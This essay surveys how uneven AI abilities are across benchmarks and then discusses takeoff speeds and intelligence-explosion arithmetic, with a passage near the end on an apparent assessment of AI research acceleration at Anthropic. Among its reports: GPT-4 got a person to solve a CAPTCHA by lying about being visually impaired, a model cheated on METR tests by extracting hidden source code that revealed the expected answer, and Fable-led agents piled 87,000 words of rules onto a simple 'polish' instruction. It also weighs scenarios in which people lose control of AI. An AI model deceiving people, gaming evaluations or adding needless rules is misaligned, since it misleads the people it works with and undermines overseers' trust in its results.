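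Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant study, describes a real case in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. For more than a year, models had been able to summarize a book for a slide presentation, but they had to draw the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image generator good enough to draw an entire slide, including the text, and the presentations improved at once. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for a single problem that holds back a whole system. AI companies look for such problems and concentrate on them, so he expects progress to come in sudden jumps.

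The arithmetic underestimates success in jobs where a worker can notice a failure and try again. A step that works half the time succeeds 87.5 percent of the time with three attempts, and over 99 percent with seven. A weak step does the most damage when a failure goes unnoticed or can't be undone. In one season of the AI Village, a project that gives models a computer and a goal, Google's Gemini kept missing the buttons it tried to click while running an online merchandise shop. It concluded that the website was broken, so it had no reason to work on its clicking.

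An AI can also get help with a step it does badly. A gap in its abilities protects people only if it can't hire, trick or persuade someone to fill it. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve medical reviews, a job that would have taken people about twelve years of work. It couldn't email scientists to ask for unpublished data, but a human colleague could do that in an afternoon. The helper doesn't have to know what the help is for. Schneider mentions that GPT-4 once got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software, by claiming to be visually impaired.

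### Whether the gaps will close

An AI's weaker abilities might stop mattering even if they never catch up with its stronger ones. Mollick discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities stay uneven but grow until even the weakest exceeds the human level, while the human level hardly changes. An AI could be much worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still be better at it than any person.

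Morris and colleagues measure a model's jaggedness relative to human performance. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. The model's jaggedness index is the spread of these results across tasks. A model would count as perfectly smooth if it had the same strengths and weaknesses as people, or if it were better than people by the same amount at every task.

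They compare two Google models on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gave it an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and had an index of 0.91. A model that scored one standard deviation above the human average on one task and three above it on another would have an index of 1. It would count as more jagged than Gemini 3 Pro even though it had no weakness that a typical person could exploit.

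Two tests are too few to show a trend, and these two exaggerate it because neither allows scores far above the human range. A model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they concede that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself the abilities it lacked.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains how AI can improve a great deal without becoming more even. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with planks that sag more when the pylons are further apart. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters, but 80 percent of the walk across is on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 meters. This makes the bridge much safer,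 but 80 percent of the walk is still on the long spans. If any span under 6 meters is safe, though, the unevenness no longer matters, which is Pueyo's point.

One of the two main reasons people expect the gaps to close is that general reasoning may spread from field to field. A model that has learned to plan, check its work and follow unfamiliar instructions could use those skills in a shop without having trained on shops. Toner associates this expectation with the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over any job people do from home. In Shu and Wei's terms, such a spread would mean that most abilities have a lot in common. The 15 puzzle example is weak evidence against it, since that model was trained on only one kind of problem and had little to generalize from.

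The other reason is that AI may take over AI research and work on its own weaknesses. Gans's bridge shows why this could help. Doubling the pylons evenly adds two to every 10 meters and cuts the average span underfoot to 3.4 meters, but putting both new pylons in the long span cuts it to 2.5 meters. An automated researcher has to find the weaknesses first, though, and it needs some way to tell whether a change has helped. Both are easiest where results are easy to check, which is where AI is already strongest. Automated research might therefore make AI's abilities more uneven before it evens them out.

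Toner accepts that either reason may turn out to be right, and that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things. But she doubts that a drop-in worker will arrive before less complete systems have transformed the world. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The fluid will end up at one temperature, but on the way there it forms swirls that stay very hot or very cold for a long time. The order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and who is still able to respond. Toner therefore wants people to start applying AI now to safety research and to defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that these abilities don't lag behind.

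## How uneven the strongest AI models of 2026 are

On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model was "almost" an AGI, by which he meant an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer. He called the model a "jagged AGI" because it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks.

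His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, since using a computer is usually only part of a job. On the remaining tasks, the newest models range from far above human experts to below a competent assistant. They are furthest ahead in mathematics and theoretical physics, and about level with the best people in forecasting and much of programming. They are behind people at deciding what is worth doing and judging whether a result is any good.

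### Mathematics and physics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, so researchers can no longer use it to compare the strongest models.

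Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that for its October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems. The model solved or made progress on roughly 370 of them, or 9 percent. Few mathematicians make progress on that many research problems in a lifetime, so a model can be far ahead of people and still fail at most of what it tries. A human also had to steer the model to its proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

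*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the test, the test can show that it is better than them but not by how much. The calculations were also well defined, so a physicist had already found a question with a definite answer.

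### Forecasting and programming

Between May and August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, treats this as a statistical tie. A tie doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but the prediction will hold only if the bots stop improving at about their current level.

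For programming, the most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's researchers find out how long a skilled person needs for each of a large number of tasks, have a model try the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In the usual version of the curve, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, and it may need only a few minutes.

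Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, but they succeed only half the time on tasks of that length. If the odds of success were inversely proportional to task length (b = 1), a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 90 percent of three-hour tasks and would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A worker who failed at half of all three-day assignments would not keep the job for long unless the failures were easy to spot and trying again took almost no effort, as is often the case with software.

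The exact number of hours is not very reliable. METR added 36 hard tasks to an older set of 222, and for 31 of the new tasks, specialists only estimated how long a person would take (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

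Equal steps on METR's graph may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

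Whatever the true time horizons are, METR often couldn't find experts who did better than the best models at programming and optimization. In some long experiments on improving machine learning systems, the models beat the specialists who took part.

Programmers do more than pass tests, however, and models are uneven even within programming, their best field. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its internal agents. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 grades changes to software by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. A maintainer may reject code that runs correctly, for example because it duplicates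 something the project already has or makes the next change harder. In Anthropic's comparison of models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable got the best score with 49.1 percent.

### Work that somebody has to judge

METR also tried tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, including one in which models had to invent new ways of testing AI. METR's researchers found none of the proposals useful enough to adopt, even though the models' training data presumably included plenty about the field. According to Antipov, the models kept designing familiar tests with automatic scoring, even when METR explicitly asked for something else.

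They were also poor judges of such work. Their grades matched the researchers' fairly well when the proposals came from a weaker model, but were too high when the proposals came from a model as strong as themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 rated some of GPT-6 Astra's proposals 0.2 higher than a human expert did. This could become a problem for a developer that wants AI to supervise AI, because the supervisor is least reliable when it grades the best work.

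In another of METR's experiments, models graded critiques of philosophical arguments. The best models did better than METR's estimate for experts who had five minutes to think, but no public model reached the level of experts with fifteen. The models' judgment on this task is therefore close to human level, but far below their results in mathematics. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he wants much more work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

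Tests based on real jobs give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's overall ranking. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on professional work in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 percent.

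Whether a model that scores 12 percent outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Specialists would presumably score far higher in their own fields. But a chip designer would probably score close to zero on the law and biology, so the model could still beat any single person who took the whole test. Such a model might be close to superintelligence if the term is defined by comparison with individuals, but far from it if the comparison is with groups of experts.

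Running a business requires many judgments and months of work. Mollick told Fable to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time per month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about parks and waterworks that cities are about to build. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced such a plan. Fable estimated a 20 to 40 percent chance of success.

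Fable produced a good plan, but Mollick stopped before it could take anyone's money, so whether it could have carried out the plan is unknown. All fifteen businesses that Andon Labs let models run lost money, which suggests that Fable would have struggled. Mollick suspects that a few hours of human help per week could make a real attempt possible. If he is right, the model lacks only a small part of what the job requires, but that part currently determines whether the business makes a profit.

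Gaps in taste are easier to see than to measure. Mollick asked Fable to recreate W. H. Auden's notoriously demanding 1941 literature course in a form people would enjoy. The model researched all 35 major works on the syllabus and annotated poems with what Auden had written about them. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Mollick isn't sure whether to call this bad taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

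凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Mollick had Fable lead a group of agents that built three-dimensional virtual worlds. The agents produced 328 worlds of very mixed quality in two days, so Mollick told them to stop making new ones and polish those they had. A few days later, he discovered that they had built a bureaucracy to carry out this instruction, with 87,000 words of rules. A human manager would probably have sensed that "polish" didn't call for so many rules, although human organizations sometimes produce similar rulebooks.

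### How to measure a profile

A single score can't separate knowledge from planning, because most tasks need both. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to the high jump. An athlete who clears 85 percent of jumps may be excellent or may have faced low bars. Someone who knows the athlete can clear two meters can predict the next jump.

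The researchers took 19,535 questions from 22 existing tests and had two AI models rate how much each question demands of 18 mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities because the raters disagreed too much, and merged the rest into eight because questions that need one ability often need certain others. They then used the right and wrong answers of six AI systems to estimate each system's level in each ability.

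The calculation starts with a margin, m, which is the system's level in an ability minus the level the question demands. For a question that needs n abilities, the margins combine into

z = a − ln[(e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−mₙ)) / n]

and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant a is the same for all systems. Small margins have the most influence on z, so one weak ability can ruin an answer however strong the others are.

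A question might need level 3 in factual knowledge and level 2 in keeping track of objects. The six systems average 5.59 in the first ability and 0.29 in the second, so their margins are 2.59 and −1.71. With a set to zero, the chance of a correct answer is 26 percent. It would be 61 percent if the margins were averaged, because knowledge could then make up for poor tracking of objects. Prunty and colleagues chose the harsher formula because it did well at recovering the profiles of simulated systems, and they leave the question of whether real tasks behave that way to later work.

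| Ability | Average level of the six systems | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 57% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 46% |

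The right-hand column would suggest fairly even abilities with one weak spot, while the middle column shows a steep decline from knowledge and conversation to planning and reasoning about objects. Both columns describe the same answers, so most of the unevenness in the profile comes from the ratings and the formula. The method is designed to work this way, but an error in the ratings would therefore distort the profile. The three weakest abilities are also the hardest to distinguish from the others with this method.

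The numbers don't show whether the models are better or worse than people, because no people took the test and level 4 in one ability may not be as hard as level 4 in another. The test also didn't cover the best models of 2026. The strongest it included was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several of the others were small, cheap models.

The weak abilities matter for physical work, which Mollick's definition excludes. The systems had to answer in writing, so clumsy hands or poor cameras can't explain their trouble with objects. A robot that relied on one of them would have a poor understanding of where things are and what they can be used for, in addition to the difficulty of controlling its motors.

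Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work what mattered most in their jobs. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in all six, while coding ranked second to last of 18 activities overall. People judge AI largely by its programming and mathematics, where developers have put most of their effort, but neither skill matters much in most workers' jobs.

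### What one general ability would explain

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a single number, called a general factor, can summarize most of the differences between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine scores on many tests into one scale. The pattern seems to support the view that AI's abilities will rise together and that the gaps will close as they do.

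A made-up example shows why this doesn't follow.

| | Mathematics | Shopkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Competent person | 50 | 60 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated across the three models, so one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet every model is much better than the person at mathematics and much worse at running a shop. Factor analysis subtracts the average score on each test before comparing the models with each other, which removes any weakness they all share.

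The six systems in the study by Prunty and colleagues come close to this pattern. They differ in overall level but have nearly the same relative strengths and weaknesses, and the differences between abilities are much larger than the differences between systems.

A strong general factor is still informative, because it suggests that weak fields will improve along with strong ones. In the example, whatever improved mathematics from A to C also tripled the score in shopkeeping. If that score kept rising by ten points per model, the fourth model after C would pass the person. But the factor alone isn't enough to predict when that would happen, because the analysis doesn't include the person's score.

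The factor may also simply reflect the size of training budgets. A larger budget pays for more data and more practice in every field, which would make scores rise together even if the abilities had nothing in common. In that case, a developer that spent its whole budget on mathematics could still produce a Savant.

### Which gaps are closing

The unevenness of 2026 would matter less if it were disappearing. Some of it is, and very quickly.

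| Test | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best model | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Professional forecasters' lead over bots, per question | 20 points, spring 2025 | 0.26 points, summer 2026 |
| METR time horizon | about 1 hour, March 2025 | up to 27 hours, November 2026 |
| Designing new AI tests for METR | clearly inadequate, about a year earlier | some nearly acceptable, none adopted |

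Forecasting is the most informative row. Models closed most of their gap with people in only a year, by spring 2026, even though predicting an election or a ceasefire takes judgment and nobody can prove the answer in advance. But every forecasting question eventually has an answer, so it is easy to score thousands of predictions against what happened. Models may still trail people at designing tests or polishing a website more because that work lacks a score than because it takes judgment. If so, people can count on keeping each remaining advantage only until someone finds a way to score the task.

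AI progress has been hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, a new model had raised it from about 5 hours to about 12, and she thought her forecast was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is quite close to that forecast. The comparison isn't exact, since METR has added harder tasks, and the error bars in March already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

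Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time-horizon charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimated time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with data from inside the AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that agents complete at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict.

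A gap that large is hard to dismiss, and it matches what Epoch found when it gave models its own work. The slow growth is less conclusive, because researchers give agents messier tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this reading, since it describes agents that take on increasingly complex tasks and succeed more often. By September, the company thought it had the equivalent of a research intern that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

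The kind of weakness that persists has also changed. In April 2025, Mollick was already using the term "jagged AGI" for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison 2025). Those models were unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to find out where they worked. By November 2026, he thought the problem was no longer simple errors or invented facts. The term still applies only because the standard has moved from getting things right to knowing what is worth making.

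### A first superintelligence with this profile

Suppose a developer improved today's models until one was clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's lower bar. If the present pattern held, that system would be very far ahead in mathematics, programming and much of science. It might be only slightly better than a good professional at choosing which project to pursue, and might still overrate its own work. It would be more capable than Savant, because even its weak fields would be near the human level, but its abilities would be much more uneven than Generalist's.

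The pattern might not hold, since developers are working on these weaknesses. Public models also lag behind the ones developers use internally. OpenAI's October results came from a model that nobody outside the company could use, and the first superintelligence would probably also be unavailable to outsiders for some time.

Researchers have the least test evidence about the abilities that would matter most in a conflict with people. They can count proofs and completed programs, but they can't ethically let a model try to turn an army against its government or manipulate a minister for a year. A model that runs a shop badly might also be bad at conspiring, since both require long plans and predicting what people will do. But social cognition was among the strongest abilities in the study by Prunty and colleagues, so it would be unwise to rely on that inference.

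When human experts score a model's philosophical judgment by how often it agrees with them, a model with better judgment than theirs will lose points for disagreeing. In mathematics, a proof is correct whether or not its readers would have thought of it, so a model can show that it is better than everyone. Some of the difference between the models' results in the two fields may therefore come from the scoring, but this can't explain all of it. METR's researchers could have recognized a good new test even if they would never have invented it, and whether customers buy something doesn't depend on experts' philosophical judgment.

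## How long a modest lead would stay modest

A system only slightly better than the best people could be far ahead of them within a year. People who expect the first superintelligence to be weak may therefore still expect a decisively superior one soon afterward. If they are right, there would be little time to learn from the weak one. The passage from roughly human-level AI to a system far beyond people is called the "takeoff". Newman expected it to last years, if not decades, while Bostrom thought it might be over in days.

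### Fast and gradual takeoffs

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He considered a slow one improbable. In a fast one, people would have no time to respond, so everything would depend on what they had prepared. He reasoned with a simple fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

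Optimization power is the skilled effort spent improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, each improvement adds to the optimization power available for the next. Bostrom also thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, because a new system could improve quickly by using untapped resources, such as spare computers or the contents of the internet.

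The internet example is less convincing now than when the book came out. Early readers asked why anyone would build a human-level machine that reads at enormous speed without first letting its less capable predecessors read the internet. Developers did train language models on much of the internet, long before the models could do a professional's work. By the time a strong system exists, weaker ones will probably have used up most of the easy gains.

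The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a more general argument of this kind. He thinks that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have merely very powerful AI, which will already have changed the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he suggests calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. This is slow only compared with the takeoff lasting days that Bostrom discusses. World output now grows about 3 percent a year and takes some 23 years to double, while doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

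If Christiano is right, the first superintelligence will appear when many other AI systems are almost as capable, so its lead over people with loyal AI of their own could be small.

Economic output may be a poor way to time a takeoff, though. It rises only after businesses have adopted a technology, and an AI could become dangerous inside its developer's data center well before that. Critics of Christiano's test expect that if people lose control of AI, it will happen before growth speeds up. In that case, the four-year doubling would not happen in time to serve as a warning, even if the technology had improved in small steps.

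Small steps can also follow each other quickly. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually but steeply. The article discusses a model by Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. His forecast includes no sudden leap, but a system like Generalist would still be out of date after about a year.

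### Whether each improvement comes sooner than the last

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion assumes that AI does all AI software research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The model's outcome then depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

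To double efficiency once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last one did. But twice as many researchers are now doing that work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the growing difficulty and the growing workforce cancel out, and progress continues at a steady pace. Above 1 it accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

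| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 5,800 years | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years | about 320 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | about 38 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2 days | about 15 months |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 55 months. Genewein and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the curve must eventually level off into an S shape. Genewein and colleagues don't know where it would level off for AI research, because AI has only just begun to automate that research.

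The first and last rows use the two ends of the range for r in Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden's own model, with 1.2 in the middle. Their estimate is compatible with an explosion in little more than a year and with no explosion over a period as long as recorded history. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, reports that overall they found a roughly 60 percent chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. Their model also assumes that r falls as software approaches its limits.

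Estimates from actual software don't narrow the range much. Researchers at Epoch AI got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for image recognition. Efficiency is fairly easy to measure, but hardly anyone has kept records of research effort, so estimates often rely on stand-ins like the number of people publishing in a field. Stockfish has better records than most software, but nobody knows whether research on chess programs resembles research on language models.

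A worse problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the past, so the data can't show what happens when only the researchers multiply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises their output by only 46 percent (a factor of 2^0.55). With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 22 percent longer than the one before, so there would be no explosion even though r is above 1. All ten doublings would take 14 years instead of three.

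However, better software also lets experiments run on less hardware. If a test that used to need a thousand chips now needs five hundred, a fixed stock of hardware can run twice as many tests, and the simple model holds again. It doesn't hold if the most informative experiments have to be large. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it possible that many new algorithms work well only in very large training runs, in which case researchers with fixed hardware might never discover them.

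### What ten doublings would buy

Doubling efficiency lets a developer get the same result with half the computing power, but it doesn't make the result any better. After ten doublings, a company could run about a thousand copies of a model for the former cost of one, or train a new model as if it had a thousand times the hardware. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much better the new model would be. Its abilities might grow in proportion to computing power, or each equal step in ability might take ten times as much computing power as the last, in which case exponential growth in computing power would produce only slow, steady progress.

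They combine hardware and software into one measure, effective compute. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Each factor is uncertain, and some estimates of the factor for algorithms are as high as 6.

At tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain takes three years. Ten doublings at r = 1.2, which give about the same gain, take slightly longer. An intelligence explosion of that strength, limited to the hardware that existed when it began, would therefore only keep pace with what the industry now achieves by improving its software and buying more computers. This is partly because the first doubling is assumed to take six months, which is close to today's pace of software progress, a threefold gain per year or a doubling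 every seven and a half months. A developer that suddenly gained a huge AI workforce would probably begin much faster. If its first doubling took one month, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take about six months.

The Policy Lab expected models to gain about 0.8 units a year on its scale of ability. If a year of progress corresponds to tenfold growth in effective compute, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth, would add roughly 2.4 units. Top performers are about 2 units above ordinary experts, so a system that started level with the top performers would end up slightly further above them than they are above ordinary experts. That is a large margin, but well short of Titan, unless margins on test questions greatly understate the difference in what a mind can do. The developer could instead use the gain to run a thousand times as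 many copies, which would be more dangerous if the copies worked well together.

Genewein and colleagues think AI could get from the human level to superintelligence in four ways. One is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. The others are further growth in computing power, a new kind of AI, and large groups of agents that are superintelligent together. None of these three requires r to be above 1. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, without accelerating, it would be ten billion times larger after a decade.

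Several frictions could slow this growth. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending by two and a half every year, and they may run out of good training data, though models can generate some. More advanced systems may need so much computing power that few copies can run. Current methods may also reach their limits by the end of the decade. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know whether these frictions will be negligible or substantial.

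Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and software would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by about 75% each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The owner of the first superintelligence could therefore keep its lead for only a few years, provided that rivals could get the software and the first system did nothing to stop them. By then, both people defending themselves and people who wanted to misuse AI would have access to comparable systems.

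### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the feedback loop has begun comes from Anthropic, which let METR's researchers examine its internal data between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

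METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's researchers said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

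*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Those who made the guess also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Those bottlenecks largely determine how long a modest lead would last.

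If the pace has doubled and stays there, a modest superiority becomes decisive in half the time, so a change that would have taken ten years takes five. If the pace keeps doubling each year, from twice the old pace in the first year to four times in the second and eight times in the third, the same change takes two and a half years.

An earlier analysis gives some reason to expect a single increase in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Two straight lines, the second steeper, predicted the data best. If each advance had been speeding up the next, a curve that kept getting steeper should have done better. Mowshowitz sees a similar pattern in Anthropic's public models, which could fit a single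 jump followed by the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out.

### How much work a doubling takes

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in labor inside the company. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Progress comes from better software and larger training runs, and AI researchers mainly speed up the software. If the two contribute equally and the growth of training runs doesn't change, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better software takes experiments as well as labor. If these matter equally, labor has to increase ninefold (three squared). Cotra's own range for the increase in labor is four to nine times.

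After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra thinks that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

By the same arithmetic, the next doubling would be harder than the first. For progress to reach four times its original speed, software would have to improve seven times as fast as it originally did, and labor would have to reach 49 times its old level, more than five times what the first doubling required. Ideas would also have become harder to find in the meantime. The second doubling could still happen quickly, since an AI that replaces researchers adds far more labor than one that assists them.

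Tadepalli doubts that AI labor caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy them more computing power, and he estimates that, after accounting for this growth in research compute, AI labor contributed less than half of the acceleration. If so, METR's findings are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because much of the speed-up required more chips.

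Davidson takes a position between these two. METR's findings persuaded him that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the odds that an explosion would follow. Extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the more extreme claims about bottlenecks. He had always thought a later shortage more plausible, and he still considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

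### Noticing it in time

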